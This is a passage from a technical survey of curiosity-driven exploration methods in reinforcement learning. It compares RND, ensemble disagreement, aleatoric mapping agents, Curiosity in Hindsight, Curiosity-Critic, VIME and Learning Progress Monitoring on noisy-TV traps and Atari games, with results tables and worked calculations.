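Burda and colleagues tested RND on six games in which rewards are hard to find, with these final mean scores:

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
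| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent using pseudo-counts had previously reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level and scored 6,600 points in its best run. One RND run visited all 24 rooms, passed the level once and scored 17,500 points. Even without any extrinsic reward, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms. Burda and colleagues then changed only the prediction task, from matching the target network's output for the current frame to predicting random features of the next frame. The second version did much worse on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Solaris* and about the same on the other three games. This comparison is the best evidence that the choice of prediction task mattered.

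These scores are no longer records. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there, so it does not need a bonus to lead the agent back to a distant room.

The agent's behaviour also shows that rare states are not always useful. Once it had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous positions stayed rewarding because they are hard to reach and so seldom appear in the agent's experience. They also found that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and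 the last room lies behind two doors. To save keys for these, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for that reward, so the agent reached the last room only rarely, by luck.

Outside the hardest games, the evidence is mixed. When Bellemare and colleagues added their bonus to A3C, a standard learning algorithm, and tested it on 60 Atari games, the number of games in which the agent failed to beat random play by at least 50% fell from 15 to 10. Taiga, Fedus and colleagues later tested several bonuses, including pseudo-counts and RND, with one stronger learning algorithm in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020). The bonuses raised the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in other games they brought no meaningful gain over having the agent act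 at random a small fraction of the time. The methods that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than these occasional random actions in games where exploration is easy.

Bellemare co-authored both papers. The results may be compatible, since a bonus can make up for A3C's poor exploration. Either way, a high score on *Montezuma's Revenge* is weak evidence that a bonus will help on another task.

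### A memory of the current episode

Count-based bonuses and RND measure novelty over all of training. Savinov and colleagues instead measure it within each episode, using a memory that starts empty. An observation is novel if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from any observation in memory.

Their method needs a network that can judge this from pictures. They train it on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience. Pairs at most $k$ steps apart serve as examples of "reachable", and pairs much further apart as examples of "not reachable". At each step, this network compares the current observation with every entry in memory and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. The method takes the 90th percentile of these scores, $C$, because the maximum would let one mistaken comparison decide the result. For episodes of fixed length, the reward is

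$$r^{i}=\alpha\left(\tfrac12-C\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. New places earn a positive reward and familiar ones a negative reward, so an agent that runs in circles loses reward from the second lap on. The observation enters memory only if its reward exceeds a threshold. If every observation went in, the current one would always be a single step from the last, and nothing would ever count as novel.

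Savinov and colleagues tested the reachability method in randomly generated three-dimensional mazes, where the agent scored 10 points each time it reached the goal, and averaged the scores over 30 runs. In the mazes with the rarest rewards, PPO alone scored 8.6, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and colleagues 11.2, and the reachability method 24.7. A version that kept retraining the comparison network as the agent learned scored 40.5. An agent that had access to its true coordinates and earned a bonus for each new patch of floor scored 54.3.

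The contrast was sharper when the agent had no goal. On a measure of how much floor the agent covered, the reachability method scored 475, PPO with no reward scored 191 and the curiosity module scored only 72, so curiosity had made exploration worse. The agent could fire a gadget as one of its standard actions, which marked the walls in ways the module could not predict, and it learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. According to Savinov and Lillicrap, the marks are predictable in theory, but predicting them takes more physics than such an agent can learn. Removing the fire action raised the module's score only to 87. Savinov and colleagues suspect that the agent then stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most.

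They give two reasons why their method should resist a television. First, all the shows eventually enter memory, after which none is novel, even if their order stays random. Second, changing the channel takes only one step, so the new picture is always easy to reach from the previous one.

### Ten pictures or endless static

The first reason depends on the number of pictures. Suppose a television has ten pictures and shows one at random at every step, and the agent earns the exact count bonus, $\beta/\sqrt{N}$. After 1,000 viewings, the agent has seen each picture about 100 times, so the bonus is a tenth of its initial value. By then it has earned about $186\beta$ in total.

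Suppose the screen shows static on the 200 black-and-white pixels of the earlier example. There are $2^{200}$ possible pictures, about $10^{60}$, so the agent will never see the same one twice. Every picture has a count of one, so every viewing earns the full $\beta$, and 1,000 viewings earn $1{,}000\beta$. An exact count bonus therefore protects the agent from a television with ten channels but not from one showing static.

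Approximate counts can do better, depending on which pictures the method treats as alike. For example, after $m$ frames of static, a density model that estimates each pixel separately gives black and white a probability of about one half each. Training on one more frame raises the probability of each pixel value in that frame by a factor of about $1+1/m$. For a frame of 200 pixels, the pseudo-count is then roughly $m/200$, so after 20,000 frames, the method treats a new picture of static as if the agent had already seen it 100 times. But a model that treats all static as alike may also treat two real rooms as alike when they differ only in a small detail, such as a key on the floor.

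RND has the same weakness in another form. Its fixed target removes randomness from the answers the predictor learns, but the screen still produces new pictures. The bonus fades only if the predictor learns to match the target on static it has never seen, and a deterministic target does not guarantee that this happens quickly. The one-step argument for the reachability method covers static in principle, but in practice the comparison network must classify a picture it has never seen as one step away from the room with the television.

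### Measuring the pull of a noisy room

In experiments so far, the results depend heavily on the environment. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which count bonuses reliably avoided noisy TVs in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent in MiniGrid sees a list of tile types, such as "blue door" or "grey wall", instead of pixels, so a television can show far fewer different pictures. Noisy TVs still make some novelty bonuses less effective in MiniGrid. *CIG* (2026) reports that APT, which rewards an agent for reaching states far from those it has already stored, did well on the MiniGrid task ObstructedMaze but lost its advantage when the experimenters added a noisy TV.

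*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested RND directly. Its agents moved through a continuous four-room maze from a start in the top-left corner to a goal in the bottom-right. Each observation included an extra number, which changed at random at every step in the bottom-left room and was always zero in the other rooms. The agents could influence the noise only by entering or leaving that room.

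One study compared PPO plus RND with a goal-conditioned agent without an exploration bonus. The agent learns a representation of each state and moves towards states whose representations resemble the goal's. When it visits a region without finding the goal, training makes that region's representation less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on.

The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, and it kept doing so after it had found the goal. To measure coverage, Bastankhah and colleagues divided the space into cells, counting different values of the random number as different cells. Without noise, the RND agent visited 82% of the cells and the goal-conditioned agent 90%. With noise, the RND agent visited 91% and the goal-conditioned agent 36%. The noise raised the total from 121 cells to 371, with 275 of them in the noisy room, so high coverage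 mostly shows that an agent spent time there.

This shows that RND is not immune to noise, although the distracted agent still usually reached the goal. Its success rate was 90% without noise and fell by about 11% with it, while the goal-conditioned agent's was 98% and fell by about 8%. The noise was also mild, consisting of a single random number instead of a screen of static. The comparison somewhat favors the goal-conditioned agent, which receives a description of the goal from the start, while the RND agent learns where the goal is only by reaching it. The two agents also differ in much more than the bonus, so the noise may not explain the whole difference in time.

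In a second experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the random number with an extra direction of movement that the agent fully controlled. The start and the goal lay on the same level, so moving up or down was never useful. The RND agent visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, and the goal-conditioned agent about 40%. This maze contained no noise, so even a perfect noise detector would not have kept the RND agent on the goal's level.

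## Estimating the noise and subtracting it

The RND agent stayed in the noisy room because its bonus rewards any unfamiliar input, including random numbers from which there is nothing to learn. Other methods go back to predicting what happens next, but try to reward only the part of the prediction error that more experience could remove.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe the task with a standard formula from statistics, which splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three terms:

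$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

The noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. If the same model were trained many times, each time on a different sample of experience, the bias would be the gap between the average of the models' predictions and the true average outcome. The variance would be how much the predictions differ from one another. More data reduces the variance, so a curious agent should look for situations where the variance is high, but it observes only the total error.

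### Several models that disagree

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, estimate the variance by actually training several world models, five in their experiments. Each model starts with different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t^{i}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left\|f_j(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\right\|^2$$

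Here $f_j$ is the prediction of model $j$, $k$ is the number of models, and $\bar f$ is the average of their predictions. If the agent has never opened a door, the models' predictions of what is behind it depend heavily on their starting weights. These predictions differ, so the agent earns a reward for opening the door. Once all five models have trained on the corridor behind it, they make the same prediction and the reward disappears.

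The models' predictions for static also converge, although the static stays unpredictable. On the screen of 200 random pixels, even the best prediction has a squared error of 50. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of the frames it has trained on. After $n$ frames, the average for one pixel still varies by chance from model to model, with a variance of about $0.25/n$. Over 200 pixels and five models, the expected reward is about $40/n$, rather than $50/n$, because the formula measures distances from the models' own average instead of the true one. The reward therefore falls from about 0.4 per step after 100 frames to 0.004 after 10,000, while the prediction error stays at 50.

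Pathak and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by another 0, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after training had converged, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. They also compared disagreement and prediction error in the nine-room maze, with a reward for reaching the exit. The two did about equally well without a television, but disagreement did better when the agent had a television and a remote control.

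The formula does not contain the actual next observation, so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it. It can then improve its policy by following the gradient of the reward instead of by trial and error. After 700 interactions, a real robot arm trained this way made contact with unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for prediction-error curiosity trained by reinforcement learning. But the two curiosity methods differ in both the reward and the training method, so the comparison is little evidence about noise.

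An ensemble takes more compute because it requires training several models. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, add that ensembles are hard to scale up and often converge too early on the same outputs, so the reward disappears while there is still something to learn. Researchers still use the method in forms that need less compute. *InDRiVE* (2025), a paper on autonomous driving, trains a set of small predictors on the features of a single world model and rewards their disagreement.

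### Predicting the size of the noise

*Aleatoric mapping agents*, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed, need only one network. For each pixel $j$, it predicts a mean $\hat\mu_j$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_j^2$, which is its estimate of the squared error to expect. The agent subtracts the predicted variance from the actual error:

$$r_t^{i}=\sum_j\left[(x_{t+1,j}-\hat\mu_j)^2-\eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\right]$$

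The constant $\eta$ sets how much to subtract. Nobody tells the network how noisy each pixel is. It learns this by minimising

$$\sum_j\left[\frac{(x_{t+1,j}-\hat\mu_j)^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2}+\lambda\log\hat\sigma_j^2\right]$$

Predicting a higher variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. If the average squared error on a pixel is $v$, the loss is lowest at $\hat\sigma_j^2=v/\lambda$, so with $\lambda=1$ the network learns to predict the average squared error. On the random screen, this is 0.25 per pixel, or 50 in total, so with $\eta=1$ the agent receives a reward of $50-50=0$. In a new room, it should still receive a positive reward, because the error is larger than the predicted variance.

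*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, the published version of the paper, tests this reward against methods that many researchers had thought immune to noise. In MiniGrid, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise trapped the prediction-error agent and RND but hardly affected the ensemble or the aleatoric mapping agent.

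The trap in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* was harder to avoid. The agents learned from curiosity alone, and an extra action replaced the next frame with a random greyscale photograph. Over five runs per method, the trap caught the pixel-prediction agent, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, RND and the ensemble. The aleatoric mapping agent did much better than all of them. The ensemble did even worse in *Super Mario Bros.* when random pixels replaced the photographs.

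The ensemble can fail despite the $40/n$ calculation because the calculation assumes that the models ignore the current picture. Once the agent has called up a photograph, the models have to predict the next frame from a picture they may never have trained on, so they can disagree again at every press. The paper gives a similar explanation, that ensembles stop measuring epistemic uncertainty well when a trap contains many new states. In the maze, by contrast, the television hung on one wall, and the exit reward gave the agent a reason to leave it.

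Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap in an unmodified game, *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, and the agent cannot predict when its dynamite will explode. An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. A version that subtracted the predicted variance avoided the trap and covered more of the maze. According to the preprint, being trapped raised the score because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car.

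These results depend on the settings. In MiniGrid, the aleatoric mapping agent visited 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it when $\lambda$ was 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, which should make the subtraction exact, it visited 85 without the noise and only 5 with it. The researchers think this is because MiniGrid observations are mostly empty, which makes the network less likely to predict high variances. In *Super Mario Bros.*, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased the distance covered from 616 to 1,092 without the television but reduced it from 715 to 451 with the television. A designer would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing what noise the agent will meet. The game comparison also favours the new method somewhat, since the researchers tuned its settings but ran RND, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and the ensemble with default or near-default ones.

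The paper acknowledges that the variance estimate can also be wrong in unfamiliar places. An overestimate there would cancel the reward where the agent has the most to learn.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start from a bet on a hidden die. Someone bets on a six and loses. She could not have predicted this, but she can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, and given that, the loss makes perfect sense. Someone who did not know the rules could not make this inference and might learn something from another bet. Their reward therefore measures how badly the agent's model accounts for an outcome with the benefit of hindsight:

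1. After each step, a *generator* network receives the old state, the action and the outcome. It produces a code $z_{t+1}$ for the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted.
2. A *reconstructor* network $f$ tries to reproduce the outcome from the old state, the action and the code.
3. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for putting too much into the code:

$$r_t^{i}=\frac{1}{\kappa}\left\|x_{t+1}-f(x_t,a_t,z_{t+1})\right\|^2+\log\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})}$$

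The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms. The networks are trained to minimize the sum, and the policy is trained to maximize it.

Without the penalty, the code could copy the outcome. The reconstruction error would quickly fall to zero everywhere, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The penalty is positive, on average, if the state and action help to predict the code, because the code then contains something the model could have predicted.

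On the random screen, the code is allowed to contain all 200 pixels, because nothing in the state predicts them. The reconstructor copies them and the reward falls to zero. When the agent opens a door, the code is not allowed to contain the corridor behind it, because that door always leads to the same corridor. The reconstructor has to learn to predict the corridor without the code, and the agent earns a reward until the reconstructor does.

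In practice, a third network estimates the penalty by comparing each code with codes from other steps. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward vanishes under ideal training, even in a random world, if the networks can represent that world exactly.

They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error agent that learns its own features, and tested both versions in a small maze without extrinsic reward. With no noise, both agents and RND explored the whole maze. When some of the obstacles moved at random, BYOL-Explore got little further than halfway, while the hindsight agent and RND still explored everything. In another version of the maze, standing still added a layer of random pixels to the picture. BYOL-Explore stood still endlessly and RND did much worse than before, but the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise.

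The hindsight agent also scored far higher than BYOL-Explore in *Bank Heist*, but score is a doubtful measure of exploration in that game because Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw a trapped agent score well. The results on *Montezuma's Revenge* are more convincing because Jarrett and colleagues counted the rooms each agent discovered. With sticky actions and no extrinsic reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the hindsight code did not hurt performance when there was little noise to remove. Jarrett and colleagues ran each of these tests three times.

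### Learning which errors will remain

Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic starts from a different goal, a world model that is accurate about everything the agent has visited. Ideally, the agent's reward for each training update would equal the total reduction in the model's error over all past transitions. Calculating this would require testing the model on all of those transitions at every step.

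However, most of the sum cancels. Suppose the model's error on a transition is 10 when the agent visits it, and later updates reduce it to 8, then 5, then 4. The improvements are 2, 3 and 1, which add up to $10-4=6$. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, each visit therefore contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error that remains at the end of training.

The agent does not know the final error in advance, so a second network, the *critic* $\phi$, learns to estimate it:

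$$r_t^{i}=e_t(s_t,a_t)-\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the world model's current error. The critic trains on the error that remains on the same transition just after each update of the world model. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn faster than the world model, because judging how hard something is to predict should be easier than predicting it. Setting $\phi$ to zero gives the ordinary prediction-error reward, and replacing $\phi$ with the error after the latest update gives a one-step version of the improvement reward that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991.

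They compared nine methods in the 30-by-30 grid described earlier, where the left half shows fixed patterns and the right half shows random pixels. The table gives the world model's final error on the left half (mean and standard deviation over five runs) and the share of time that the agent spent there late in training:

| Method | Final error | Late steps in the left half |
|---|---|---|
| Critic that knows the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |
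| Curiosity-Critic with a neural network | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a separate average for each cell | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
| RND on the agent's coordinates | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Random actions | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | about 0% |

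The neural critic's estimate of the noise on the random cells was within 5% of the true level by step 400 of 35,000, well before the world model had learned the patterns. RND did well when it received the agent's coordinates and badly when it received the pixels, so its resistance to noise depended on its input.

One-step improvement did worse than random actions, although it was meant to solve this problem. A single update moves the prediction towards the frame the model has just seen, so the error on that frame can fall even if the frame was pure noise. However, the open grid favours random movement, so the result does not mean random actions are better in general.

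Time spent in the left half does not fully explain the ranking. The agent with visit counts spent more time there than the random agent but ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its error to the time it spent on noisy cells, but the random agent spent more time on them. The world model trained on one observation at a time, so the order of the visits may also have mattered.

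This small workshop study from 2026 ran on a laptop and covers one artificial world. It shows that subtracting a learned baseline can work when half the world is easy to learn and the other half is impossible to learn. The study leaves out ensembles, aleatoric mapping agents and Curiosity in Hindsight, so it does not show that Curiosity-Critic would beat the other noise-resistant methods. It also does not show that Curiosity-Critic would work on images from a game.

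### Noise for one learner and a pattern for another

A pseudo-random number generator follows a fixed rule, but its output looks like random noise to any learner that cannot work out the rule. Pathak and colleagues give the physical example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey the laws of mechanics, but predicting where each one will end up is so hard that a robot rewarded for prediction error could play with them indefinitely.

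All four methods can make the robot put the keys down, but they do so by treating what is hard to predict as noise. If every model were linear, they would do the same with the earlier screen that turns white when exactly one of two visible switches is on. The models in an ensemble would all predict 0.5 for each pixel, so they would agree. An aleatoric mapping agent would learn a variance of 0.25 per pixel and subtract it. A critic would learn that the error never falls. In each case, the reward would drop to about zero, even though a nonlinear model could learn the rule.

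In the formula at the start of the section, the linear models' error is bias. An ensemble doesn't measure bias, because its members can all be wrong in the same way. A predicted variance or a critic's baseline includes bias, because it is learned from whatever error is left. In Curiosity in Hindsight, the code can absorb the bias. The code is supposed to contain nothing predictable from the switches, but if the network that checks this is too weak to learn the rule, the code can include the colour of the screen without the network detecting it.

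The opposite failure can occur if the networks in Curiosity in Hindsight don't capture everything unpredictable about an outcome, because the remaining error keeps earning a reward. Jarrett and colleagues found that a little error remained in their experiments but didn't trap the agent. They argue that leftover error traps the agent only when it is concentrated in particular places, such as around one object.

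Bhaskara and Wang defend suppressing difficult material. They accept that a limited model's baseline includes error that a better model could remove. But they argue that subtracting the baseline directs the agent towards what its model can still learn, which uses the model's limited capacity efficiently. This is a good argument for a fixed model. If the linear model can never learn the rule for the switches, further visits to that screen are as useless to it as visits to static.

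But the argument assumes that the agent can predict early on what its world model will eventually learn. The critic trains on the model's current errors, which may be much larger than those it would make after more practice. Suppose the model needs 1,000 visits to a screen before it begins to learn the pattern, but the critic settles on a high baseline after 100. The reward then falls to zero, and the agent leaves before the model has had enough visits to learn the pattern.

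Bhaskara and Wang point out that the critic corrects itself when it underestimates the noise. The reward stays too high, so the agent keeps coming back, and each visit gives the critic more data. Overestimates aren't corrected this way because the agent stays away, and the critic gets new data only if the agent returns by chance or learns something relevant elsewhere. Their grid can't show how serious this problem is, because it has no cells that are learnable but hard.

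The defence is also weaker if the designer plans to train a larger model later, because an agent that avoided everything too hard for the small model will have collected little of the data the larger one needs. The published paper on aleatoric mapping agents mentions a warehouse robot distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. Subtracting the unpredictability would send it back to work, but might leave it with too little data to learn what the other robot is doing.

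## Rewarding learning progress and information gain

An agent that subtracts a noise estimate has to guess how well its world model will eventually predict something. Schmidhuber's 1991 solution avoids this guess by rewarding improvement the model has already made.

### The fall in error

In the one-step form that Bhaskara and Wang tested, the reward is the model's error on a transition before training on it, minus its error on the same transition afterwards:

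$$r_t^{i}=e_t(s_t,a_t)-e_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)$$

If a new room's prediction error starts at 100 and halves with each visit, the improvement reward is 50, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, adding up to the initial error of 100. The error on the screen of 200 random pixels stays at 50, so the screen should give no reward once the model has settled on its best prediction. A blank wall that the model already predicts perfectly also gives no reward.

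In practice, the one-step form did worse than random actions in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, because it can also reward an update on pure noise. In the 2000s, the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed a version that compares errors on different observations instead. Their agent divides its experience into regions of similar situations and tracks the average error in each:

$$\text{progress}_R(t)=\bar e_R(t-\tau)-\bar e_R(t)$$

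Here $\bar e_R(t)$ is the mean of the most recent errors in region $R$, and $\tau$ is the delay between the two averages. Memorising one frame of static earns no reward, because the next error is measured on a new frame.

An agent that kept a single average error across all regions could lower it by watching static for a while and then turning to a blank wall, even though its model had learned nothing. The same thing can happen within a region that contains both the static and the wall, so the method depends on drawing the region boundaries well.

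### What one toss says about a coin

Instead of measuring errors, an agent can measure how much an observation changes its beliefs. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown rules of the environment, $\xi_t$ for everything the agent has experienced so far, and $p(\theta\mid\xi_t)$ for its current belief about the rules. After action $a_t$ and outcome $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives a new belief. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, define the information gain as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief from the old one:

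$$\mathrm{IG}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta\mid\xi_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\big\|\,p(\theta\mid\xi_t)\big]=\int p(\theta\mid\xi_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid\xi_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{p(\theta\mid\xi_t)}\,d\theta$$

Information gain is zero when an outcome leaves the agent's belief unchanged. Its average over the possible outcomes is the expected information gain, which the agent can compute before it acts.

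Suppose an agent considers every bias of a coin, from always tails to always heads, equally likely. It gives heads a chance of one half, so the surprisal of the first toss is 1 bit. If it knew the bias, the toss would still be unpredictable by 0.72 bits on average over the possible biases. The remaining 0.28 bits are what the toss is expected to tell the agent about the coin. The same split works later on:

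| | Expected surprisal | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | 1 bit | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| After 50 heads in 100 tosses | 1 bit | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses | 1 bit | 0.99993 | 0.00007 |

An agent rewarded for surprisal would toss a fair coin forever, because each toss earns it one bit. If the agent is instead rewarded for information gain, the first 100 tosses of a coin of unknown bias earn it about 2.7 bits in total, on average, and the first 10,000 earn it only about 6.

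However, static still earns an information-gain reward at first. If the agent treats each of the 200 pixels as a separate coin of unknown bias, the first frame gives it about 56 bits of information. After 100 frames, a new frame gives about 1.4 bits, and after 10,000, about 0.014. A television can therefore hold such an agent's attention for a while, but the agent loses interest as the reward shrinks.

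### Beliefs about the weights of a network

For a coin, Bayes' rule takes one line. For a neural network with thousands of weights, the exact new belief is generally out of reach. VIME approximates it with a *Bayesian neural network*, in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent acts and observes the next state.
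2. It calculates how this one transition would change the means and standard deviations.
3. It computes the KL divergence between the changed weights and the old ones, which has a simple formula because each weight follows a bell curve.
4. It divides the result by the typical (median) divergence on recent runs, multiplies it by a constant $\eta$ and adds it to the extrinsic reward.

The same change in a weight's mean earns a larger reward when the model was more certain about that weight, meaning its standard deviation was smaller. If the mean moves by 0.1, the divergence grows by 0.5 when the standard deviation was 0.1, but only by 0.005 when it was 1.

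The division in the fourth step keeps the reward at a useful size, but it also means the bonus no longer fades just because little is left to learn. If every divergence shrinks by the same factor, the scaled reward does not change. The agent still prefers the most informative transitions. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the lack of fading does no harm, because the differences between divergences vanish once the model has learned everything.

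VIME was tested on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as getting a car out of a valley, with ten random seeds for each. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its controls almost never reached the goal, while VIME did significantly better. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) repeated the comparison on three tasks and again found a large advantage for VIME. It then replaced VIME's assumption that the weights vary independently with a better approximation, and exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks. The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so the quality of the approximation seems to matter a good deal.

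VIME also connects information gain to learning progress. In later work, Schmidhuber described progress as compression, measured by how many fewer bits the agent needs to describe its whole history after an update. Houthooft and colleagues show that if the network's belief is exact, this saving equals the KL divergence for information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped. They tried both orders and noticed no significant difference.

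### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues consider Bayesian networks too expensive for images and return to measuring errors. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), takes its inspiration from evidence that people track their own progress when they explore. It uses two networks:

1. A world model $f$ predicts the next observation. The agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error, $\varepsilon$, in a queue that holds about the last 100 steps.
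2. An *error model* $g$ learns from this queue to predict the error for a given observation and action. Both networks train at the same moments, so the recorded errors always come from the world model as it was before its latest update.
3. The reward is the error that $g$ expects from the previous world model, minus the actual error of the current one:

$$r_t^{i}=g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t$$

On static, $g$ learns the average error and the current error is about the same, so the reward averages zero. Because $\varepsilon$ is a logarithm, the reward measures proportional improvement. Halving an error gives a reward of 0.69, whether the error falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

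LPM closely resembles Curiosity-Critic, which also compares an error with a learned estimate. But Curiosity-Critic estimates the error that will remain at the end of training, so a high current error increases its reward, whereas in LPM it reduces the reward.

Hou and colleagues first repeated the digit test that Pathak and colleagues had used for ensembles. LPM's rewards for the predictable and the random transitions both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps and for a time gave the random transitions a higher reward. A third method, EDT, rewards states far from those already seen in the episode, and it gave the random transitions a higher reward throughout the test.

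They then measured exploration without extrinsic reward in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, averaging over ten runs. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the picture changed to a random photograph when the agent stood idle. LPM visited the most states in both, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, EDT was ahead with 1,276 states, compared with about 1,269 for LPM, inferred from its published average.

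Over the three versions, LPM led the next-best method by 7.6%. That lead is weakened as evidence because LPM also visited 13% more states with the noisy wall than without it. Noise should not help an agent explore, so either the wall had some side effect or results vary by this much by chance. The MountainCar test is similarly close. When the car could trigger noise, LPM's coverage fell from 76.5% to 67.0%, while the ensemble's fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. LPM lost far less, but its 6-point lead under noise is small for five runs with a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

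On Atari, the agents also received the game's score as extrinsic reward, and LPM came first in four of six comparisons. When idle actions made random photographs appear, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, the best method in *Space Invaders* without noise, dropped to zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

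### A lower bound is not a monotone relation

Hou and colleagues also offer a theorem that links LPM's reward to information gain. It assumes that the probability of the data $D$ depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ only through their error:

$$\log p(D\mid\theta)=-c\,\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)+\mathrm{const}(D),\qquad c>0$$

It defines the reward as

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)\big]-\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta_D)$$

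where $p(\theta)$ is the belief before the data, and $\theta_D$ is a choice of parameters that explains the data at least as well as the new belief does on average (in log-probability). The theorem then has three parts:

1. $r\ge \mathrm{IG}/c$.
2. If $\mathrm{IG}=0$, then $r=0$.
3. If $r=0$, then $\mathrm{IG}=0$, provided that the probability of the data is not constant and that different errors always give it different values.

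From this, the paper concludes that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain. A monotone relation would mean that more information never brings less reward. The theorem does not say this, and neither does its proof, which replaces one average with a larger quantity and so arrives at an inequality. Keeping the terms that the proof drops gives

$$c\,r=\mathrm{IG}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big]+\Big(\log p(D\mid\theta_D)-\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]\Big)$$

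The two extra terms are never negative, but they can rise while the information gain falls. For example, take ten candidate models that are equally likely beforehand, with $c=1$ and $\theta_D$ the best of them:

| Errors after seeing the data | Information gain (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five models have error 1, five have error 10 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Nine models have error 1, one has error 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 1.38 |

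The data in the first row cast doubt on half the candidate models. The data in the second row rule out only one, so the agent learns less from them, but its reward is higher because that model predicted the data so badly.

The theorem also does not match the algorithm, because it averages over every model that the agent considers possible, whereas LPM has a single world model and averages its recorded errors. A second theorem is meant to show that this averaging is necessary, because comparing just two models could produce a negative reward despite a positive information gain. But its counterexample needs a model that explains the data better than $\theta_D$, even though Hou and colleagues set $\theta_D$ to the model that explains the data best. The experiments do not depend on either theorem, and they are the reason to take LPM seriously. Its link to information gain is plausible but unproven.

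### When two steps teach the same thing

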